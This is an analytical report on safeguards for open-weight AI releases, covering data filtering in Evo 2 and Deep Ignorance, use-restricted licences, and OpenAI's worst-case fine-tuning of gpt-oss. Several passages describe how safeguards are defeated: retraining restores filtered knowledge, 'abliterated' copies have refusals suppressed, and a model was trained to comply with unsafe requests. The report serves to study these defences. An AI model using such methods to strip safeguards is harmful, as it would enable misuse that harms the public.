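Evo 2 is a model of DNA that the Arc Institute launched with the chip company Nvidia in 2025. It learned to predict the next letter of a genetic sequence, much as a language model predicts the next word. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* puts the training set at 9.3 trillion letters from more than 128,000 genomes. Arc left out of this data the viruses that infect eukaryotes, organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as humans, other animals and plants. A comparison by Nvidia lists this exclusion under safety for both Evo 2 and the earlier Evo. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) quotes the developers' reason, that an openly shared model should not spread the ability to design viruses that cause human disease.

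Excluding eukaryotic viruses from Evo 2's training data had a measurable effect. Its developers found that it predicted the sequences of these viruses less well than those of viruses that infect bacteria, which had stayed in the data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) tested how well Evo 2 predicts the effects of mutations in human viruses. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the model's rankings of mutations had an average correlation of 0.034 with laboratory measurements, which is close to guessing.

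Two groups then tested whether further training could restore what the exclusion had removed, and both found that it could in part. Black and colleagues' retrained model did somewhat better than chance at a prediction task on a virus it had never seen, but clearly worse than an existing specialised tool. They did not test the design of new sequences, and they withheld their code and some details of the method because of the risk of misuse. Wei and colleagues found faster recovery in some cases, and signs that the filtered model already contained some of the relevant information, but its predictions about mutations remained weak after retraining.

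Despite both results, the exclusion still offers some protection, but Arc could not have relied on it alone. The sequences Arc removed from its training set are still public, so the protection depends on how much skill and effort it takes to add them back.

Excluding the virus data made Arc's model less useful. Black and colleagues note that limiting what such models can do with viruses may also hold back vaccine design. A developer with no interest in safety would normally have kept the data, since broader coverage makes a better product and leaving the data in requires no decision. The most plausible other motive is fear of criticism, because a public model that was good at designing human viruses would have alarmed many people.

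Arc's claim is also unusually easy to check because, according to Asimov Press' *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes*, Arc released the training data along with the code and weights. Researchers can search the data for the viruses that should be missing. Developers of language models seldom allow this kind of check. Casper and colleagues complain that model cards often omit how much data the developer filtered and how much computing the filtering took.

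### Deep Ignorance and the cost of filtering

The most detailed public test of filtering in a language model is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), with and without biology text that could be relevant to weapons. To avoid working with truly dangerous material, they measured "proxy" knowledge, meaning harmless facts from neighbouring topics.

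Their filter works in two stages. A program first looks for technical terms from a list and keeps every document that contains fewer than two of them. More than 90% of documents pass this stage, which takes almost no compute. A small classifier then examines the rest and discards those it scores as likely to contain the unwanted knowledge. A stricter version skips the classifier and discards every document with two or more listed terms, which came to 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage.

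The researchers tried four combinations of the two versions. The table gives the range across the four filtered models.

| Test | Unfiltered model | Filtered models |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy knowledge, multiple choice | 43.0% | 34.0% to 36.8% |
| Proxy knowledge, each answer scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% to 26.8% |
| General ability, average of four tests | 56.1% | 55.5% to 57.9% |

On the second test the filtered models did about as well as random guessing, and their general ability hardly changed.

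The researchers then attacked the models by retraining them on the kind of text they had filtered out, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as models with the best safeguards added after training. The difference was even clearer when the retraining text was harmless. Further training on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's processing of dangerous topics, but did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models. This matters for open weights because many people retrain models for ordinary purposes and could remove a fragile safeguard by accident.

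Filtering the data took little computing. Training one model took about 3.14 × 10²² arithmetic operations, while building the two-stage filter and running it on all the data took 2.62 × 10²⁰, or 0.83% as many. Using the classifier only in the final stage of training reduced this to 0.61%. These figures exclude staff time and the value of harmless text that the filter removed.

Filtering costs so little that it is hard for a developer to cite expense as a reason for not doing it. But a careless developer could also afford to run a crude filter and announce it. A record of what the filter removed and how the model performed under attack would be better evidence of care than an announcement. O'Brien and colleagues found that several frontier developers, including OpenAI, had mentioned filtering, but that none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they judged the result.

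Filtering also has limits, some of them serious:

- Filtering does not stop a model from using documents that someone supplies, and none of the defences in the study, alone or together, withstood retraining combined with such documents.
- Ten thousand steps is not very much. Each attack ran for about 17 hours on two GPUs, and continuing for longer would have cost little. O'Brien and colleagues think good training text would be harder to get than computing, since the dataset and tests they used had cost more than $200,000 to make.
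- The models were small and weak by the standards of 2025, had no training as chatbots, and faced mostly multiple-choice questions.
- Filtering seems to work for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies such as abusive language, which a model can pick up from many kinds of text.

The University of Oxford's announcement of the study (2025) was worded less carefully than the paper. It quotes Casper as saying that the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training. The experiments support only the narrower claim that acquiring them took much more retraining than before.

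Filtering may have held up better here than in Evo 2 partly because good text is hard to find. Somebody has to collect and select useful documents for a language model, whereas genetic sequences already exist in the form a DNA model needs. The comparison is loose because the studies used different measures.

Later work suggests that developers could go further. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that removing individual words or passages became more effective as models grew. It warns that this could reverse beyond the 7 billion parameters it tested, if larger models can learn a skill from the few examples that slip through. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with steps, interspersed with normal training, designed to make the model worse at predicting medical text, their stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their 1-billion-parameter model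 then needed over 20 times as much retraining text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one with filtering alone.

### Llama 3.2 and the European Union

Developers sometimes withhold part of a release for reasons unrelated to danger. In September 2024 Meta released Llama 3.2, which included two vision models that accept images as well as text. Its terms grant no rights to the vision models to people living in the European Union or companies based there. The exclusion does not apply to the text-only models, or to people using a finished product that contains a vision model. Meta had said in July 2024 that it would keep its upcoming multimodal models out of the EU because regulation there was unpredictable.

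Even without that explanation, the pattern would suggest a legal motive. If Meta had thought the vision models too dangerous to publish, withholding them only from European developers would have done almost nothing to reduce the danger, since people elsewhere could download the weights and pass them on. By contrast, Meta withheld Chameleon's image output everywhere, which is consistent with a safety motive.

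### The cases ranked by cost

None of these developers has published how much it gave up by holding a part back, so the order below, from most to least, is a rough judgement.

| Case | Given up | Other motives | How easily reversed | What outsiders can check | Safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voicebox | All use of the model by others | Reputation | Meta can publish at any time | That the model is missing | A detector for its audio |
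| Llama 3.2 vision models | Developers in the EU | Regulation, the stated reason | Meta can change the terms | The terms | None needed |
| Evo 2 | Accuracy on a large class of viruses | Fear of criticism | Retraining restores part of it | Training data, weights and tests | Data exclusion, with tests of its effect |
| Chameleon | Image output | Copyright, embarrassment | Meta can publish the full version | That output is text only | None known beyond disabling the output |
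| Kyutai's text-to-speech | Cloning of new voices | Possible sales, though Kyutai later gave cloning away | Kyutai can publish the encoder | The missing encoder and the watermark result | A test of watermarks |
| VibeVoice | Very little, as copies remained | Bad press | Microsoft can restore the code | Dates and remaining files | Monitoring, then preset voices in the next model |

Voicebox ranks first, although Meta only had to keep its files private, and Llama 3.2 ranks second, although safety played no part in what Meta withheld. Meta's detector and Kyutai's watermark test took real work, but either company could have withheld the same part without them. Evo 2 is the only release in the table whose gap required safety work, because Arc had to choose which sequences to exclude before training the model.

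## Acceptable-use licences from Llama to Muse

Kyutai and Arc protected their releases by leaving something out, whereas an acceptable-use licence leaves the files complete and forbids some uses. Its effect depends on whether people obey the terms and whether anyone enforces them. Meta, Google and Nvidia have all published weights under such licences. By late 2026 Meta and Google had also published models without use restrictions, which gives some idea of how much they had valued the restrictions.

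### How a use-restricted licence works

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 under a typical acceptable-use licence. The *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) grants a free, worldwide right to use, copy, change and redistribute the model, provided the licensee avoids a separate list of forbidden uses. People accept the licence by clicking a button, or by using or distributing any part of the model.

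Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) sorts forbidden uses into five groups. The longest covers illegal acts and violations of other people's rights, from terrorism and malware to practising medicine without a licence. The next covers activities that could kill or injure people, including military work, weapons development and the operation of critical infrastructure. The other three cover deception, failure to tell users about a system's known dangers, and connecting Llama to tools built for unlawful purposes. The policy also forbids removing safety measures or restoring functions that Meta has disabled.

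Much of this list repeats the criminal law. Someone planning to make a nerve agent already faces prison, so a possible contract dispute with Meta adds little deterrence. The terms matter more for generally legal uses that Meta doesn't want, such as working for an army or controlling a power station.

Meta tries to keep the terms attached to every copy. A company that distributes Llama 4, or a product containing it, must include the licence and display the words "Built with Llama". If the company uses Llama or Llama's output to improve another model and then distributes that model, the model's name must begin with "Llama". Licensees also promise not to let others use Llama for forbidden purposes, which could be hard for a cloud company with thousands of customers.

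If a licensee breaks any term, Meta may end the agreement, and the licensee must then delete the model and stop using it. Meta has no technical means of enforcing this.

Usually only Meta could sue for a breach of the licence. A fraud victim could sue the fraudster under ordinary law, but would normally have no claim under the licence because the victim is not a party to it. Meta could ask a California court for damages or an order to stop the use. But contract damages usually cover only the suing party's own loss, and Meta loses almost nothing when somebody uses a free model to send spam. Copyright law can provide stronger remedies, but only if Meta owns a copyright in the weights, which is doubtful.

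The licence is more useful to Meta as a defence. Meta offers no warranty, excludes liability for lost profits and several other kinds of damage, and requires licensees to cover third-party claims over their use of the model. A company that worried only about lawsuits would want all of these terms, and probably the list of forbidden uses too, since the list helps it argue that it never approved of the misuse.

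### Clauses from Google, Nvidia and the RAIL family

This kind of licence predates Meta's. Responsible AI Licences, or RAIL, were proposed in 2018 and became widely known in 2022, when the research collaboration BigScience used one for its language model BLOOM and the image model Stable Diffusion came out under another, CreativeML OpenRAIL-M. OpenRAIL-M has some unusual restrictions, such as a ban on using the model to give medical advice. Anyone who passes on the model or an altered version must include the same restrictions in the new licence as an enforceable term.

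Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* set similar terms for its family of small open-weight models. People who distribute an altered Gemma may add their own terms, provided these don't conflict with Google's. Google also reserves the right to restrict, "remotely or otherwise", any use that it reasonably believes breaks the agreement. OpenRAIL-M has nearly the same wording. Google could block a customer of its own cloud service, but it gave up that power over downloaded weights when it published them.

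Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) also applies to altered versions of Gemma, and Google may update it from time to time. It is unclear whether someone who downloaded Gemma in 2024 would have to obey a ban that Google added later.

Nvidia's Open Model License is narrower. A user's rights end automatically if the user disables or weakens a safety guardrail without substituting a substantially similar one that suits the use. Another Nvidia licence, which covers speech models among others, has a similar guardrail clause but no exception for substitutes.

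The exception makes the clause more sensible. A hospital might have good reason to replace a filter that blocks all talk of drug overdoses with one written for doctors. Llama 4's terms appear to forbid this. They also appear to bar an outside researcher from removing the model's refusals, as in a worst-case fine-tuning test, and the policy has no exception for safety research.

The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences were written for ordinary software and restrict no uses. MIT requires users to keep the copyright notice. Apache 2.0 also requires them to mark changed files, and it grants patent rights that end if the user sues over patents in the work. The Open Source Initiative, the body that decides which licences count as open source, does not approve any licence that excludes a field of activity. OSAI Index (2025), an academic catalogue of how open AI models are, notes that this is one reason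 Llama 4's licence lacks the Initiative's approval.

| Terms | Forbidden uses | Duty when passing the model on | Removing safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Long list in a separate policy | Include the licence, show a label, start new models' names with "Llama" | Forbidden |
| Gemma terms | Separate policy that Google may update | Add no conflicting terms | Forbidden |
| OpenRAIL-M | List attached to the licence | Write the restrictions into the new licence | No separate rule |
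| Nvidia Open Model License | Uses that conflict with Nvidia's ethical terms | Include the licence | Ends the user's rights unless a similar safeguard replaces it |
| MIT and Apache 2.0 | None | Keep the notices | Allowed |

### Which terms the newest models carry

Several of these developers have since dropped use restrictions for at least some models. Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0 in April 2026. DeepSeek attached RAIL-style restrictions to the weights of its V3 model in December 2024 but released R1 under MIT a month later. In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, under Apache 2.0. *Introducing Muse Glimmer* (Willison, 2026) contrasts this "clean Apache 2.0 license" with the "janky Llama licenses of old". Thinking Machines, a newer American developer, never used such restrictions for its main model, which has 975 billion parameters. *Inkling* (Willison,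 2026) lists it as Apache 2.0 from the start.

In 2024 Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, adopted a community licence that kept a list of forbidden uses. The main change was to require companies with more than $1 million in annual revenue to buy a separate licence.

In October 2026, Meta similarly released its larger model, the 816-billion-parameter Muse Spark Open, under a new Muse Model License. Riley (2026) reports in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* that the licence forbids military and critical-infrastructure uses. It also requires products to carry a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label and sets conditions for companies that sell access to the model.

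Users can't always tell which terms apply. Nvidia's site offers a Google model under the Nvidia Open Model License and lists Apache 2.0, the Gemma terms and the Gemma policy as additional information. Apache 2.0 permits uses that the Gemma policy forbids, so users would need legal advice to know whether those uses are allowed.

### Safety clauses and commercial clauses

Meta tells developers that the restrictions in the Llama licences help to ensure responsible use, but some have nothing to do with it. Fortune (2023) highlighted a clause in Llama 2's terms that required any organisation with more than 700 million monthly users in the month before release to ask Meta for a licence. Meta kept the clause through Llama 4, and can refuse such a request for any reason. The *Llama 2 Community License Guide* from SK Telecom, a South Korean operator, names YouTube and TikTok as services above the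 limit, besides Meta's own. Both compete with Facebook and Instagram. The clause takes no account of what a company wants to do with the model, and a startup with 1,000 users and no safety staff needs no permission.

The licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 also had a rule against competing models. Meta forbade the use of Llama 3 or its output to improve any large language model other than Llama 3 and its derivatives. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) does not contain this rule and requires only that models improved in this way carry the Llama name.

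Under the Muse Model License, a company that sells Muse Spark Open as a hosted service needs a separate agreement with Meta once its gross revenue passes $20 million over 12 months. Developers who adapt the model or build it into their own software pay nothing. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) refers to "limited commercial terms" and makes no safety claim for them. The new limit could affect any successful hosting business, whereas the old Llama limit affected a few of the world's largest companies.

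Meta could still use its hosting agreements for safety by requiring hosts to monitor for abuse and close accounts. If it published such a requirement, the $20 million clause would be much better evidence of safety effort than if it were just a way to collect money.

A commercial clause is easier to enforce than a safety clause. Meta's announcement lists seven services that offered Muse Spark Open on the first day, including Groq, Together AI and Nebius. Companies that sell access to a model have to advertise it, unlike people who use it to write malware. The companies also have measurable revenue and assets worth suing for. Meta has a direct reason to pursue a host that doesn't pay, but it gains little money from pursuing a spammer.

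There is little public evidence that either kind of clause is enforced, and Meta seems to tolerate one kind of safety breach that a quick search would reveal. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosts many copies of Llama models labelled "abliterated", which means that someone has altered the weights to suppress refusals. These include versions of Llama 3.2, whose terms forbid the removal of safety measures.

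### Whether a court would enforce the terms

In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), Peter Henderson of Princeton University and Mark Lemley of Stanford Law School argue that many of these terms are probably unenforceable in the United States, mainly because copyright may not cover model weights. A licence normally permits something that the law would otherwise forbid, such as copying a novel. But American copyright protects the work of human authors, and an automated training process sets a model's weights. If nobody owns a copyright in the weights, people can copy them without permission, even after the developer ends their licence.

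The developer could still sue for breach of contract, but a contract binds only those who agreed to it. Someone who gets a copy of Llama from someone other than Meta may never have seen Meta's terms, and a court might not accept that using the model amounts to agreement. Federal copyright law also overrides some state contract claims, particularly those that would give a company rights like copyright where Congress gave it none. Henderson and Lemley see recent court decisions moving further in this direction. They also expect little help from laws against computer hacking and breaking digital locks, which makes sense for open weights because the developer has invited everyone to download them.

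They expect terms against building competing models to be even less likely to hold up in court than terms against harmful uses. This is a bigger problem for Llama 3's old rule than for the Muse hosting clause, because a host that signs an agreement with Meta has plainly consented to it, and Meta can stop promoting a host that refuses.

When Henderson and Lemley wrote, no model developer had sued for damages or an injunction to enforce such terms. The only sanction they found was the suspension of accounts on hosted services, which developers cannot use against someone running a downloaded model. The lack of lawsuits may mean that developers doubt their terms would hold up in court, or that they have never looked for breaches. Henderson and Lemley are also predicting how judges would rule, and a sympathetic case might turn out differently.

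Henderson and Lemley see some benefit in this weakness, because broad terms can discourage honest research and restrict competition. They would rather have legislators decide which uses of AI to ban, but accept that developers have fewer means of preventing harm in the meantime.

### How restrictions disappear from derived models

A use restriction can reach the next user only if the person passing on the model includes it. Researchers call the loss of these terms licence drift. For example, someone might fine-tune Llama to summarise legal documents and post the result on Hugging Face labelled "Apache 2.0". A developer who sees that label could then build an application without learning that Meta forbids some uses.

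In *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), Jewitt, Li and colleagues traced licences from 364,000 datasets through 1.6 million models on Hugging Face to 140,000 software projects on GitHub, and compared the terms at each link. In 35.5% of the links from a model to an application, restrictive clauses were lost because the application was released under permissive terms. The researchers also built a program that encodes almost 200 licence clauses and detects conflicts between them. It could resolve 86.4% of the conflicts in applications, so much of the problem seems to come from carelessness that software could correct.

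The 35.5% figure may overstate how often people break the terms. A programmer who puts an MIT licence on an application's code isn't necessarily claiming that the licence covers the model the code downloads. Even when the label is technically correct, a user who reads only that label will miss the model's restrictions.

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg found the same tendency among the models themselves. They arranged 1.86 million models on Hugging Face into family trees, with each fine-tuned model as the child of the one it came from. Licences tended to change from restrictive and commercial to permissive down the tree, often in violation of the parent's terms. The researchers had expected inheritance to work more as it does in biology, and found this drift counter-intuitive.

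Even if most people keep the restrictions when they pass a model on, the losses compound. If a third dropped them each time (an invented figure), only about 30% of copies three steps away would still carry them (0.67³). Someone at the end of the chain who ignores Meta's terms may therefore be acting in good faith, which would make a lawsuit harder to win and less fair.

A developer that cared about its restrictions could counter some of this with little effort. Hugging Face records the source model for many uploads, so a program could list every model declared as derived from Llama that has an incompatible licence label, and send its owner a notice.

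### Llama and the Chinese military

In November 2024, Reuters reported the best-known breach of an acceptable-use policy. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama* described a paper by six Chinese researchers from three institutions, two of which belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army. The researchers had fine-tuned an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing military intelligence.

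ChatBIT was probably not very powerful. Its makers trained it on about 100,000 records of military dialogue, which Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called a drop in the ocean compared with the data behind most models. The paper claimed that ChatBIT outperformed some models that were roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how the researchers measured this. Reuters could not establish whether the army had used it.

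Meta replied that any use of its models by the People's Liberation Army was unauthorised and contrary to its policy. It also argued that a single outdated American model was irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI. This marginal-risk argument may well be right. But if Llama made no difference to the Chinese military, the rule against military use had little harm to prevent in this case.

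Reuters pointed out that Meta has few ways to enforce its terms on public models. An American company would have had difficulty suing a Chinese military academy even over a closed product. The breach became known only because the researchers published a paper, so it is weak evidence of how many armies use Llama without publishing.

Three days after the report, Meta announced that it was making Llama available to American government agencies working on defence and national security, and to their contractors, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. It later extended this to some allied governments. Yet the policy for Llama 4, from April 2025, still forbids military use in general terms. In practice Meta can waive the ban for users it approves of, much as it can with the 700-million-user clause. That may be defensible as security policy, but it makes the ban a weaker sign that Meta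 thought the technology unsuitable for war.

### What licences do achieve

The same episode contains some of the best evidence that licences work on law-abiding firms. Lockheed Martin would have had little use for Meta's permission if it had been willing to ignore the policy. For more than a year, the ban had apparently discouraged American defence contractors from using Llama, while Chinese researchers used it anyway.

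Other companies take the terms seriously too. The security firm CrowdStrike reproduces Meta's Llama 3.1 licence in its product documentation. SK Telecom's guide covers permitted and forbidden uses, and is stricter than the licence on one point. It warns that a company must notify Meta and negotiate if it later grows past 700 million users, but the licence's threshold applies only to user numbers in the month before the model's release. Firms with legal departments tend to avoid doubtful cases, so a clause can change what they do even if it would fail in court.

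A hosting company that has promised not to let customers use Llama for forbidden purposes has a reason to put the same ban in its own terms and to close the accounts of people who break it. Because large companies and hosts serve many people, the licence then has some effect on many users who would never have read it.

Licences may also set norms. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption for Responsible Licensing of AI* (McDuff et al., 2024) counted on the order of 40,000 software and model repositories with behavioural-use clauses by the end of 2023. Many of their developers probably just kept the licence of the model they started from, though the terms are meant to spread that way.

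Finally, licence terms give a developer grounds to ask a website to remove material. Meta offered the weights of the first LLaMA only to approved researchers. After they leaked in March 2023, Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice against a program that downloaded them, and GitHub removed the program. Websites often comply with such notices without waiting for a court to decide whether weights can be copyrighted. The removal didn't stop the leak, since copies were already circulating, but it shows that Meta could act within weeks when it wanted to.

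### The price of a licence, and of dropping it

Drafting a licence takes some lawyers' time once, and almost none after that. Meta's agreements for Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 differ in little except the model's name, the dates and some web addresses. A developer can also copy a RAIL licence for free. The work is the same for careful and careless developers, so having a licence is only weak evidence that a developer is careful. As an invented example, if 90% of developers that invest seriously in safety attached a use policy and 80% of the others did too, seeing one would raise an observer's estimate of the probability that a developer invests seriously from 30% to only about 33%.

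Monitoring costs more, though not very much. Meta provides an email address for reporting violations of its policy and relies on other people to find them. A team of five who looked for stripped models, wrote to their owners and followed up reports might cost $1.5 million a year, assuming $300,000 per person. *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta has committed up to $27 billion to Nebius, one of the companies hosting Muse Spark Open. The team would cost less than 0.01% of that. Lawsuits would cost more, and a developer might reasonably avoid one that it expected to lose and that could establish that its weights are not protected by copyright.

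A licence doesn't show outsiders how many reports the developer received or what it did about them. Yearly figures on reports, notices and removals would be easy to publish for a developer that already had a monitoring team and difficult for one that didn't, so they would meet the test for a costly signal far better than the licence does. None of the licences described here commits its developer to publishing such figures.

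A developer that moves a model to a permissive licence gives up the right to object to misuse. Under Apache 2.0 the change is permanent for that model, because the copyright licence is irrevocable. A developer can relax a restrictive licence at any time, as Meta did for defence contractors. But if the developer rarely enforced the restrictions, dropping them removes little protection. The main loss is the influence the terms had on cautious firms.

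The commercial reasons for the change are strong. Fortune (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, presented the company's return to open weights as a challenge to Chinese models from DeepSeek and Moonshot. Developers choosing between two similar models have reason to prefer the one that needs no legal review. Permissive terms also let people rename a model. On Hugging Face, the user arpecious's *Optime 30B* carries Meta's description of Muse Glimmer under a name that does not refer to Meta. The Llama terms would not have allowed such a name for a derived model.

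European law provides another motive. Constantin explains that the EU's AI Act exempts free and open models from documentation that developers must otherwise give the EU's AI Office, unless the model poses systemic risk. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model doesn't qualify if its licence limits user numbers, but narrow and proportionate safety restrictions are allowed. A developer could therefore have dropped its commercial clauses, kept a short ban on weapons development and still qualified. The exemption is also unlikely to explain Inkling, which has 41 billion active parameters and was trained on 45 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, its training took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly above the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk.

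Google dropped its use policy for Gemma 4, and Meta did the same for Muse Glimmer, though each could have kept its policy and accepted somewhat fewer users. This suggests they valued the policies less than the additional users. Both companies may still have cared about misuse, because a developer that had concluded that such terms don't work might drop them and put the effort into filtering or testing instead. Readers can tell whether a developer did this only from the safety work published with the model.

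Both safety and commercial motives could explain why Meta licensed its two Muse models differently. The larger model is more capable, so Meta may have thought that only it was worth restricting. But other companies can also make more money from hosting the larger model, because users can run the smaller one on a laptop. The ban on military use fits the safety explanation, and the $20 million clause fits the commercial one. Meta has an obvious way to enforce the clause but not the ban.

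## OpenAI's gpt-oss: a delay and the tests behind it

OpenAI also chose a permissive licence, Apache 2.0, when it returned to open weights on August 5, 2025, with two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. It published a usage policy with them. The licence is little help in judging how much OpenAI had invested in the models' safety, but what the company did before the launch is more useful. It postponed the release, citing safety tests, and retrained the larger model to find out how dangerous other people could make it.

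### Two delays in the summer of 2025

Soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 reasoning model in early 2025, OpenAI promised an open model of its own for the summer. On June 10 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that people should not expect it in June. BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* quotes his explanation that the research team "did something unexpected and quite amazing" and needed longer. A month later he still had not explained what the team had done.

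On July 11 Altman again postponed the launch, which OpenAI had planned for the following week. He wrote that "we need time to run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas" and that he wasn't sure how long this would take. (BGR dates both posts a day later, probably because of time zones.) The models came out about three weeks later than planned.

Altman's June post didn't mention safety. If he had only wanted a respectable excuse, he could have cited safety then too, so the omission makes his July explanation slightly more believable.

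OpenAI's published results also support it to some extent. They include safety tests of Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on July 11, the day of Altman's second post. OpenAI must therefore have run at least those tests during the delay. But SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, tested a retrained gpt-oss for OpenAI and apparently finished before Kimi K2 came out, so this work began before OpenAI announced the delay. OpenAI has not published a schedule of its tests, so outsiders can't tell which results it was waiting for.

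Gizmodo reported other explanations for the delay at the time. One was speculation that OpenAI feared being outshone by Kimi K2, which had nearly a trillion parameters and wrote code well at a low price. Another came from a post by Yuchen Jin, who had heard that OpenAI "realized a big issue just before release" but would not say what it was. OpenAI confirmed neither. Jin's account could overlap with the safety explanation, since the issue might well have been a safety problem.

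### What three weeks cost OpenAI

The July delay probably lost OpenAI more attention than money. People who download a free model pay OpenAI nothing, and some of them might otherwise have paid for its hosted models. A year later, Fortune (2026) still described OpenAI's products as mostly paid. The delay may even have helped the company financially.

OpenAI still risked losing attention to its rivals, though. Gizmodo thought it could fall further behind Meta, whose Llama models many developers were already using, and BGR thought it needed an open model while its rivals had them. Kimi K2 would have come out before gpt-oss even on the original schedule, but Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking also came out while OpenAI was still testing. At about three million downloads a month, the rate the larger gpt-oss model later reached, a three-week delay would mean roughly two million missed downloads. Most of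 those users could download the model in August instead, so the real loss was much smaller.

The delay by itself is weak evidence that OpenAI invested in safety. A developer with little interest in safety could have delayed its model for just as long, and would have had good reason to if the model had a serious bug. OpenAI could also have ended the delay on any day. Most of the evidence that it invested in safety therefore has to come from the tests.

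### What the worst-case tests measured

Developers of open-weight models commonly report how often the released version refuses dangerous requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that a determined attacker would retrain the model first. So the OpenAI team retrained gpt-oss-120b itself, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none of them. This did not noticeably reduce the model's general ability. The team also trained versions to be as capable as possible, one in biology, with the help of a web browser, and another at hacking. OpenAI kept these versions private.

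The team imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software, specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts the original training run at 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, this comes to about $4.2 million, so the attacker might spend almost as much on altering the model as OpenAI had spent on computing to train it.

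OpenAI tested whether such an attacker could raise gpt-oss to the High level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. A model rated High in biology would give novices enough help to create known biological threats. OpenAI compared the retrained model with human experts and with o3, a closed reasoning model that it had already rated below High. For biology, it used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent what attackers might get from the hosted model by getting around its refusals.

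OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking to assess whether publishing gpt-oss would make open models as a group more dangerous in biology.

OpenAI's policy also tracks a third category, AI systems that speed up AI research. The team left this out because gpt-oss was far below the High level and further training seemed unlikely to change that.

### Biology: close to o3, and slightly ahead of some open models

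| Test | Expert benchmark | Retrained gpt-oss | Compared with the open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Multiple-choice questions on knowledge that experts rarely write down | 63% (80th-percentile expert), 80% (experts' most common answer) | Between the two | About level with Kimi K2 |
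| ProtocolQA: finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Below | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| TroubleshootingBench: finding errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | Below | Better than all three |

The retrained model did worse than o3 on every test in the table except the multiple-choice one, where Wallace and colleagues found it one point ahead. In the model card, which reports results for a slightly later version of gpt-oss, o3 came first on that test too.

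SecureBio's own tests had similar results. On average, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. SecureBio did not test Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking, which were released during testing. OpenAI later tested both and found them competitive with the retrained gpt-oss, which made gpt-oss look less dangerous by comparison. Wallace and colleagues conclude that gpt-oss may add slightly to the biological capability that open models already offered, but does not advance it substantially.

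This was a comfortable pass only if o3 was well below OpenAI's High threshold, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, describes o3 as close to it. On three of OpenAI's four biology tests, o3 had beaten the expert benchmarks. The exception was ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI had also begun treating another of its models, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology in July 2025. Much of the case for rating gpt-oss below High therefore rested on how well it could find such mistakes. TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI created for this study, led to the same conclusion as ProtocolQA. Scientists with doctorates wrote out 52 procedures that they had used themselves and that were not available online, and 12 other experts set the human benchmark.

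### Hacking: little gain from retraining

OpenAI tested hacking ability with public "capture the flag" contests, in which players break into deliberately flawed software to find a hidden piece of text. On the professional-level challenges, the retrained model scored three percentage points below o3. Its improvement over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error. OpenAI also built five simulated computer networks for models to attack from start to finish, and no model succeeded on any of them unaided.

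Retraining helped so little partly because gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The browser didn't help much either. The model didn't use it in 74% of attempts and found something useful with it in only 4%. Most failures came from general mistakes, such as wasting time on slow commands or dropping a promising approach too early. More attempts would have raised the score, but Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but would probably attract notice doing so on a live system.

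### How far the results could be wrong

The comparison with other open models probably makes gpt-oss look worse than it was, because OpenAI retrained its own model but not DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking, and did not give those models the same tools. An attacker could presumably improve Kimi K2 too.

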